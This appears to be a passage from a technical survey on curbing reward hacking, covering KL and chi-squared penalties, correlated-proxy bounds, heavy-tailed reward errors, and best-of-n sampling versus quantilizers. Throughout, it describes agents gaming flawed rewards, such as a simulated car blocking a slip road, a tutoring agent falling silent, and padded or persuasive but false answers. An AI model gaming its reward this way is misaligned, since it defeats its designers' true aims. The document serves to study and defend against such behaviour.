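*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that the optimal policy under a KL penalty has the form of a Bayesian update, with the base policy as the prior. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this policy can make an action at most e^(1/λ) times as likely as the base policy does, where λ is the weight on the penalty. There is no such limit if rewards are unbounded.

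A quantilizer treats all actions above the borderline alike, whereas this agent always favours a higher score. In the example, where corrupt actions score 1, good ones 0.9 and ordinary ones 0.1, this agent's average true reward is at most about 0.80, compared with 0.855 for the quantilizer. It reaches that maximum near λ = 0.14, where almost 10% of its actions are corrupt. With a larger λ it would take more ordinary actions, and with a smaller one more corrupt actions.

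Some designers reset the base policy to the agent's current policy during training. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by the same exponential factor, so k stages should end at the same policy as one stage with a penalty weight of λ/k. Ackermann and colleagues found that the observed reward was similar with and without resets, but the true reward was significantly higher with them. The result therefore depends on how training proceeds as well as on which policy is best in theory.

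### Reward hacking as a correlation that breaks down

In *Correlated Proxies*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan argue that designers choose a reward because it seems to match their aims over a familiar range of behaviour. They call an observed reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

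Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that no one would choose, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The base policy is a natural threshold because if the agent does worse than that policy, the designers would have been better off not training the agent.

One example is a motorway simulation with a few automated cars among human drivers. The designers want short commutes and reward high average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. But an automated car can also raise the average speed by stopping on the slip road. This keeps the motorway traffic moving because no one can merge, but the cars stuck behind the stopped car never reach their destinations.

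A proxy can be badly wrong in states that the base policy seldom visits. In the flat, under the previous section's base policy, the observed and true rewards have a correlation of 0.83 even though the bathroom's reading is completely false.

### The bound on lost reward

Let G(π) and Ĝ(π) be the average discounted true and observed reward of policy π, and let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the true and observed rewards under the base policy β. As long as π visits only states that β visits, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

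(G(π) − G(β))/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(Ĝ(π) − Ĝ(β))/σ̂ − √((1 − r²) χ²(d_π‖d_β))].

They state this for state-action pairs, but it also holds for states alone if rewards depend only on the state, as in the flat.

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, which gives Z (true) and Ẑ (observed). The difference Ẑ − rZ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r² under that policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its mean under π is at most √((1 − r²) χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

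The table applies it to three policies in the flat. Changes are relative to the base policy's true reward of 0.379.

| Policy | χ² | Guaranteed change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to the kitchen | 1.02 | +0.12 | +0.35 |
| Kitchen 90%, bathroom 10% | 0.82 | +0.17 | +0.28 |
| Always go to the bathroom | 17.0 | −0.40 | −0.37 |

A poorer proxy lowers the limit on the guaranteed gain, even though the factor 1/r grows as r falls. In standard deviations, that limit is √χ² × (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which is about 0.63√χ² at r = 0.9 and 0.05√χ² at r = 0.1.

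To maximise the guarantee, the agent maximises Ĝ(π) − λ√χ² with λ = σ̂√(1 − r²). The designers can measure σ̂ but have to guess r, because they can't observe the true reward. For any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct an environment where some policy improves both the proxy and true rewards but the bound is never positive, so an agent that follows the bound has no reason to leave the base policy.

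Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. If x is the gain in observed reward, in standard deviations, the guaranteed gain in true reward is

r x − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − x²).

For the three policies in the flat, this gives +0.14, +0.24 and −0.37. The new guarantee is never lower than the earlier one, but for a policy that raises observed reward, both are positive under the same condition, x² > (1 − r²) χ². The new formula therefore ranks policies more accurately but doesn't show that any additional policy is an improvement.

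### Small changes in action, large changes in state

Designers of language models usually penalise the KL divergence between the agent's and the base policy's action distributions in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues show why this can fail in other tasks. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, the observed reward includes the cost of insulin, so a trained policy gives slightly less of it at each step than the base policy does. Over time, these small differences move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

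The proof uses four states, two of which only set the correlation. The other two are A and B, and the agent can move from A to B but not back. True reward is 1 in A and −1 in B, and observed reward is the reverse. The discount factor is 0.99, and the base policy leaves A with probability 1% per step. If the agent doubles this to 2%, its visits to A fall by about a third and its visits to B rise by the same amount, but the KL divergence between the two policies' action choices in A is only 0.004.

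At a discount factor of 0.999, the two probabilities become 0.1% and 0.2%. KL falls to 0.0004, but the shift in visits is as large as before. Moving the discount factor closer to 1 can make the penalty arbitrarily small without reducing the harm. The theorem covers a broad family of divergences between actions, including KL and χ², and any penalty that increases with them.

This argument concerns drift averaged over time. If the designers instead sum the discounted KL over the whole run, the total stays at about 0.03 nats in both cases (for r = 0.5), so a penalty on it would not disappear.

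For today's chatbots, the KL penalty is the same whether it compares actions or states, because each state is the text so far, which contains the full history, as in the case from the previous section. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, where other people and programs also affect what happens next.

### Testing the penalties

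Estimating the χ² divergence between the agent's state visits and the base policy's requires a second network, which learns to distinguish the two policies' states. Its output provides an estimate of the probability ratio in each state, and the agent loses reward in proportion to that ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues train the two networks in alternation and call the algorithm ORPO. They clip the penalty to keep training stable, so the penalty is finite even in states that the base policy never visits, although the theorem rules out such visits entirely.

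They tested five tasks in which optimising the observed reward leads to reward hacking.

| Task | True reward | Observed reward | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes | High average speed | Clone of a standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic | Includes the political cost of restrictions | Leaves out some political costs | Clone of real and hand-written government strategies |
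| Glucose | Patient's health | Gives priority to the cost of insulin | Clone of a standard insulin controller |
| Chatbot | Score from a large reward model | Score from a small reward model | Language model trained on example replies |
| Tomatoes | Watered plants | Also pays for standing in a sprinkler | Policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions |

The next table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best value of λ for each penalty. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

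| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ², actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| χ², states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
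| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ², states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Penalties on action choices prevented the worst outcomes in every task but brought no real improvement over the base policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. Penalties on state visits did bring real improvement in those two tasks, although in the pandemic task they recovered only a small part of the possible gain. In the traffic task, however, the χ² penalty on states alone did worse than either penalty on actions.

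For the chatbot, χ² was also more reliable than KL. A separate language model compared the trained chatbots' replies with the base policy's and picked those from the χ² runs 52% to 54% of the time. For the KL runs, the figure ranged from 12% to 54% because one run hacked the reward.

Choosing the best λ requires the true reward, which designers normally don't have. They could instead use the theorem's largest weight, λ = σ̂, which assumes almost no correlation. With χ² on states and actions, this gives −1.85 in traffic and −12.20 in the pandemic task, so the agent still does at least as well as the base policy but gains less than with the best λ.

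In some tasks, no penalty weight λ makes a good policy score higher than both the base policy and a hacking policy. Suppose the good policy gains 1 in observed reward over the base policy at a drift of 2, and the hacking policy gains 3 at a drift of 4. The good policy beats the base policy only if λ is below 0.5, and beats the hacking policy only if λ is above 1. An appendix to *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests for this problem in several gridworlds, with ten training runs in each. In many cases, no weight on drift in state visits ranked the policy trained on true reward above both a safe starting policy and a hacking one.

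Liu, Sun and Zheng trained agents directly to maximise their worst-case reward, and report higher worst-case returns than ORPO in five environments. They also report that average returns were higher and varied less across a wide range of correlations. This is stronger evidence than the worst-case result, which the agents were trained to achieve.

### Errors with heavy tails

The guarantee for KL fails if very large errors are not rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards that equal the true reward plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that an agent can then have an arbitrarily high observed reward while its KL divergence from the trusted policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

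Suppose the base policy has an error above t with probability 1/t³. An agent could raise this probability to 10/t and otherwise behave as before. These rare cases add at least 10 to its average observed reward for any t.

| t | Agent's chance of an error above t | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

At t = 1,000,000, the agent behaves like the base policy 99,999 times in 100,000, so its true reward is hardly any higher than the base policy's. KL barely increases, while χ² increases enormously. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying KL to state visits instead of actions doesn't help, because the weakness comes from the logarithm.

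They also consider an agent that picks at random from all options with an observed reward above a threshold, much as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward returns to the base policy's as the threshold rises without limit. Taylor's bound of K/q still holds, but it allows larger errors as q shrinks.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is unbounded, weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. This can fail when the errors are not independent. Suppose the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and only answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 have an error, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The highest scores then come mostly from mediocre answers with large errors, and selecting for ever higher scores brings the average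 true reward back to 0.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for chatbots. The scores of 16,000 replies from the language model Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed and so light-tailed. A search found some word sequences with unusually high scores, but they were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed or independent.

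Designers can rule out heavy tails by limiting the reward to a fixed range, as the corrupt reward MDP does. But the limit can introduce a new error. For example, a trading program would receive the same minimum reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### An imitator is not the person it imitates

All these measures compare the agent with a base policy, which is usually a network trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to the imitator and still do things that the people would never do. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, and the imitator takes it once in a thousand times but otherwise matches the person. The KL from the person to the imitator is only 0.001. If an agent copies the imitator, the KL from the agent to the imitator is 0, but the KL from the agent to the person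 is infinite.

Training an imitator normally keeps the KL divergence from the person to the imitator small. This penalises the imitator heavily for giving too little probability to things people do, but only lightly for giving a small probability to things they never do. There is also good reason for the imitator to spread its probability over many actions in new situations, where it has seen no examples.

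Cohen and colleagues prove a formal version of this for an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward. If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second hypothesis is about a millionth as probable as the first. Data from before the event can't change this ratio, because both hypotheses have made the same predictions.

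The agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch, and its KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life will be at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats. More training data helps only because more of the simple events happen during training, and the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A KL limit of 14 nats would allow the agent to switch every time. A quantilizer over whole trajectories with q = 0.1 could make the switch at most ten times as likely as it is under the imitator.

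Their experiment gives some evidence that real language models behave similarly. An agent based on Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. Another network scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, which scored a neutral 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more of them. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once the conversation had fallen silent, the base model also assigned high probability to silence. With 10 nats, the agent did this less consistently. GPT-3.5, used as an automated judge, rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

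A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent probably differs more from real people than from the base model. When they lengthened the conversation without raising the budget, KL per word fell, but empty replies became no less frequent, and with 20 nats they became more frequent. They conclude that designers should watch total KL rather than KL per word.

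The experiment doesn't test the whole theorem. The theorem relies on reward-maximising policies being simple in general, but silence would be simple whatever reward it earned. The ideal imitator is also very different from any real network.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The imitator's action probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a person for help. As long as one model in the set is correct, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the person, so a limit on KL from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on KL from the person. The imitator asks for help less often over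 time, but nobody has a practical way to build one. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several separately trained networks, though they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the networks might all miss the same possibility.

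## Choosing among several outputs of a language model

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change a language model's weights. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A reward model is a second network, usually trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, so its score is an observed reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, describes the method as simple and usable with almost any model because it needs no extra training. It also warns that picking the top-scoring answer can worsen reward hacking if the reward model is flawed.

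A complete answer is a trajectory, and the model's own distribution over answers is the base distribution. Best-of-n sampling therefore closely resembles a quantilizer over trajectories, and developers use it far more often.

### The same cap as a quantilizer

Best-of-n can return an answer only if at least one of the n draws produced it. If the model writes answer a with probability B(a), n independent draws include a with probability at most n × B(a). Best-of-n is therefore at most n times as likely to return a as the model is to write it in a single draw. By Taylor's proof, its expected hidden cost is then at most nK, where K is the average hidden cost of the model's ordinary answers. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same limit.

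To compare the two, give each answer a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its score. The best of n answers is below u only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ. Its density at u is therefore n × uⁿ⁻¹, the formula that Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use, and its average percentile is n/(n + 1). A quantilizer spreads its choice evenly over the top fraction q. With a cap of 10, this gives:

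| | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability ratio | 10 | 10 |
| Average score percentile | 95 | 91 |
| Chance of an answer outside the top tenth | 0% | 35% |
| Chance of an answer in the top hundredth | 10% | 9.6% |
| KL divergence from the model | 2.30 | 1.40 |

Best-of-10 makes an output 10 times as likely as the language model does only at the very top of the ranking. At the 90th percentile, the ratio is 3.9. Taylor's optimality theorem shows that among all rules that cap this ratio at 10, the quantilizer has the highest average observed reward. Its average is at least as high as best-of-10's however the reward model spaces its scores, because the quantilizer is at least as likely to exceed any given percentile.

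Despite the theorem, the quantilizer isn't best by every standard. With q = 0.18, it matches best-of-10's average percentile and has a lower cap (5.5) but a higher KL divergence (1.70). Best-of-10 is therefore better for limiting KL divergence, and the quantilizer for guarding against a rare, severe error.

In the earlier example, where 1% of options are corrupt and score 1, 19% are good and score 0.9, and 80% are ordinary and score 0.1, best-of-n does as follows:

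| n | Corrupt | Good | Ordinary | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 19% | 80% | 0.261 | 0.251 |
| 5 | 5% | 62% | 33% | 0.643 | 0.594 |
| 14 | 13% | 82% | 4% | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| 100 | 63% | 37% | 0% | 0.963 | 0.329 |

The true reward is highest at n = 14 draws, but even there it is well below the 0.855 of a quantilizer with q = 0.2. With five draws, a third of the chosen answers are ordinary, and an n large enough to make ordinary answers rare also makes corrupt answers common. The quantilizer excludes all ordinary answers while making no answer more than 5 times as likely as it is under the language model.

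The cap covers one choice among complete answers. As with a quantilizer, the ratios multiply if an agent chooses separately at every step.

### Turning best-of-n into a quantilizer

To approximate a quantilizer, designers can draw N answers and pick one at random from the k that score highest. The probability ratio is then at most N/k, by the same argument as for replaying one of the top recordings. Best-of-10 is the case N = 10, k = 1. Drawing 20 answers and picking randomly between the best two keeps the cap at 10 but raises the average percentile from best-of-10's 90.9 to 92.9. Picking randomly among the best ten of 100 raises it to 94.6, close to the exact quantilizer's 95, but takes ten times as much computation as best-of-10.

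If designers know which score marks the top tenth of a model's answers to a prompt, they can build an exact quantilizer by having the model write answers until one reaches that score, which takes ten attempts on average. But the right threshold differs from prompt to prompt. Khalaf and colleagues used a single prompt in one of their experiments because reward model scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt. For a new prompt, finding the threshold requires sampling many answers.

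### What more draws can gain

Even with a perfect reward model, each extra draw improves the chosen answer less on average. In the setting of *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), where the true quality of answers is normally distributed, no method of choosing among n answers can raise average quality by more than √(2 log n) standard deviations. The next table gives the exact averages for a perfect reward model, with a quantilizer under the same cap for comparison.

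| Cap on the ratio | Best-of-n gain | Quantilizer gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.67 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.37 |

Drawing 1,000 outputs instead of 10 roughly doubles the gain but multiplies the upper limit on hidden harm by 100. If the reward model is imperfect, the gain can also turn into a loss.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this. Human judgements were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and supplied the "gold" score that counted as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers, and then used these to select answers. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, the gain in gold score fitted

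d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. They settled on this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and then confirmed it in a test with n up to 60,000.

The formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If quality peaked at n = 32, for example, the gain would vanish at about n = 59,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

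Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to features that stop being useful at the extremes. Longer answers, for instance, may be better within the range of the training data, so the reward model goes on rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Random noise in the scores would not explain the decline. If the score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher scores always raises true quality, but by less than the score. If quality and noise have equal variances, true quality rises half as fast.

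Noise can also cause a decline if it is larger for bad answers than for good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats questions with checkable answers as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose half of all answers are correct. Their scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Correct answers score higher on average, but an answer that scores above 2.85 is more likely to be wrong than right, and when n is large, the selected answer will usually score that high.

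### Is there a single best n?

According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), the true quality of best-of-n depends on the reward model only through one curve, the average true quality of answers at each score percentile. An extra draw matters mainly near the percentile 1 − 1/n, so going beyond n = 10 relies on the reward model around the 90th percentile, and going beyond n = 1,000 relies on it around the 99.9th. Designers who have checked 100 answers by hand know very little about answers near the 99.9th percentile. A quantilizer's true quality would be the average of the same curve over the top fraction q of scores.

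Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. They state it for any bounded true reward that is never negative, which is too general. Suppose the average true quality at percentile u is u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, which stays between 0 and 1. The average for best-of-n is then

n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100).

This is 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 26 and rises to 0.58 at n = 100. The theorem does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, for example if the reward model is reliable up to some score and misleading above it. That may be the usual case, but a search that relies on a single peak could settle on the wrong n.

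Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for that peak using a set of answers for which the designers have both the observed and the true scores. It can tune n, or keep n fixed and tune λ in "soft" best-of-n, which draws one of the n answers with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). A λ of 0 gives the original model, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. The cap of n applies for every λ because the chosen answer is always one of the n draws.

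In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues had a small language model write 60,000 summaries, then reversed the relation between observed and true scores for the top few percent. When they reversed it for only the top 5%, the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. A second experiment used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where true quality rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the peak and avoided the fall. The best λ was 0 when the reward model conflicted with true quality throughout.

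Finding λ requires true scores, which a stronger but slower reward model might supply for a one-time calibration. Soft selection may also work less well outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. It calls soft selection "a modest mitigation" because no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

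### A limit on average error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the decline without assuming anything about its shape. They measure a reward model's error by ε, the square root of its average squared error on the language model's ordinary answers. Taylor's argument, applied to the squared error, shows that the average squared error on the answers best-of-n selects is at most nε², so the average error is at most √n × ε. This is one of two terms in their bound on the loss in true quality. The other is the risk of drawing no good answer, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

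Whether √n × ε or Taylor's nK is the tighter limit depends on how the errors are distributed. If n is 10 and one answer in 100 has an error of 1 while the rest have none, K is 0.01 and ε is 0.1, so Taylor's limit is 0.1 and √n × ε is 0.32. If every answer instead has an error of 0.01, K and ε are both 0.01, so Taylor's limit is still 0.1 but √n × ε falls to 0.03.

Even with the n that best balances the two terms, the guaranteed loss of best-of-n shrinks only like ε^(2/3), while the lowest loss that any method could guarantee is proportional to ε. Leaving out constants, an ε of 0.001 gives a loss of 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the ideal method. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot do better in general, because n has to be large to find good answers and small to avoid answers with falsely high scores. Best-of-n comes close to the ideal if some good policy never makes an answer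 much more likely than the language model does.

Their own method multiplies each answer's probability by an amount proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and gives answers below the cutoff no probability. This is the best policy under a χ² penalty. It resembles a quantilizer, except that the multiplier rises with the score above the cutoff instead of staying constant. In the running example, the best cutoff gives 5.6% corrupt answers and a true reward of 0.850, almost the same as the quantilizer's 0.855. To run the method, designers draw n answers to estimate the cutoff, then accept or reject draws at random to match these probabilities. More draws make the approximation more accurate without making the selection more aggressive, so the guarantee does not deteriorate as n grows.

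Huang and colleagues tested both methods with 8,192 draws per question. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, compared with single answers from the language model Phi-3-Mini.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Huang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
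| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, picking the highest-scoring of thousands of answers (best-of-n) gave worse results than not selecting. With the two strongest, best-of-n did as well as the new, more cautious method. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues report its results at the best penalty weight but did not tune n for best-of-n. On this and two other sets of questions, many of the differences were not statistically significant.

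### How many comparisons a large n needs

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. It assumes that true quality is normally distributed and that the reward model learns from M comparisons between answers. It proves that the gain in true quality is at most proportional to the square root of either log M or the KL budget, whichever is smaller. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows like log n, so n should rise roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt. This makes full use of the data without the risk, present at larger n, of selecting answers that the reward model overrates.

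Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and M between 600 and 300,000. For each reward model, they found the n, up to 8,192, at which true quality peaked. For the smallest reward models, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell which fits better. With larger reward models, the difference was statistically significant. Either way, the gain grows slowly, since multiplying the data by 500 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. They chose each n using the true scores, so their peaks are what well-informed designers could reach.

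### One flaw in many wordings

Sampling uniformly from high-reward policies failed in the earlier example because 90 routes led to one corrupt room. Language models seem vulnerable to the same problem, since an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model can take thousands of forms. For example, if the reward model overrates padding, every padded version of an answer will score well.

The number of wordings does no harm in itself, because the model's distribution over answers is not uniform and the cap applies to all the padded versions together. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the similar point that whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability under the model and the number of draws. An exploit with probability 1 in 1,000 has a 1% chance of appearing in ten draws and a 63% chance in 1,000 draws.

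Choosing at random from the top tenth can still fail if many of the outputs there share a flaw, even though the top tenth may contain thousands of different texts. If the padded answers fill the top 5% of the ranking, they make up half of the top tenth, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 returns a padded answer half the time. Best-of-10 does so 40% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that high-scoring answers share flaws. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their trained models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same tendency, stronger in smaller models, when models were trained on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was not the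 only flaw. None of these experiments measured how many selected answers relied on the same error, so the parallel with the 90 routes is an inference.

Everitt and colleagues' remedy of giving each corrupt state only one place on the list might carry over to language models. Designers could sort the top answers into groups that are likely to share a flaw, draw a group, and then draw an answer from it. If eight of the ten best answers are padded and two are not, this reduces the chance of drawing a padded one from 80% to 50%. But grouping gives up the cap on the probability ratio, so it can make a rare flaw more likely. If one of the ten answers contained text written to manipulate the reward model and so formed a third group, its chance of being drawn would rise from 10% to about 33%.

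### Which model to trust

Every limit in this section is relative to the language model that writes the answers. Gao and colleagues started from models trained only to imitate human demonstrations. This is close to what Taylor had in mind, although an imitator can do things that the people it copies never would. Many language models have also gone through reinforcement learning against a reward model before anyone applies best-of-n, and the ratios from the two stages multiply.

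Suppose human writers give a certain kind of persuasive falsehood once in 100,000 answers, and reinforcement learning raises this to once in 100 because the reward model scores it highly. Best-of-10 can then return it 9.6% of the time, which is within the tenfold cap relative to the trained model but 9,600 times the human rate. If the designers select with the same reward model they used in training, selection also favours the errors that training made common, so a reward model with different flaws would be safer.

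Training with reinforcement learning can also make K harder to measure. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports work by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback became more persuasive, so human evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. Designers who estimate the average hidden cost by reading such a model's answers will tend to underestimate it.

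A trained model can still be a suitable base. Training may well make insults or dangerous instructions rarer than they are in human writing, and for those harms the trained model is the better base. For errors that the reward model can't detect or that it rewards, the earlier model that imitates human writing is more trustworthy, even if its answers are less useful.

Designers could in principle use the trained model and still keep a cap relative to the imitator, but the cap might rule out nearly every answer. Both models assign a probability to any finished text, so a program could discard answers that the trained model makes more than ten times as likely as the imitator does. But if each word is only 5% likelier under the trained model, a 200-word answer is about 17,000 times as likely. Much of that difference could be harmless, such as a preference for one phrasing over others with the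 same meaning, but a change of style and a change of substance can produce the same ratio.

### Training a quantilizer directly

Carey's game-playing clones, which imitated people rather than a language model, are probably the closest anyone has come to training a quantilizer. Khalaf and colleagues cite several methods that train a language model to reproduce its own best-of-n answers, so that it needs to generate only one answer per prompt. The same approach would work with answers drawn at random from the top tenth. No one seems to have published an example of a language model trained to keep to a fixed cap of 1/q.

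Repeating such training would quickly raise the cap. If a model learns to reproduce best-of-10 exactly and is then trained the same way again with the same reward model, its outputs match best-of-100 from the original model. Similarly, two rounds with q = 0.1 amount to one round with q = 0.01. Designers who want a cap of 10 would have to start from the original model each time they retrain.

A trained network would also copy the selected answers imperfectly, so it could exceed the cap even after one round. Designers can compute the ratio for any answer the new model writes, unlike in Carey's games, where nobody knew the probability of a human player's moves. However, a sample of answers may not include the one with the highest ratio.
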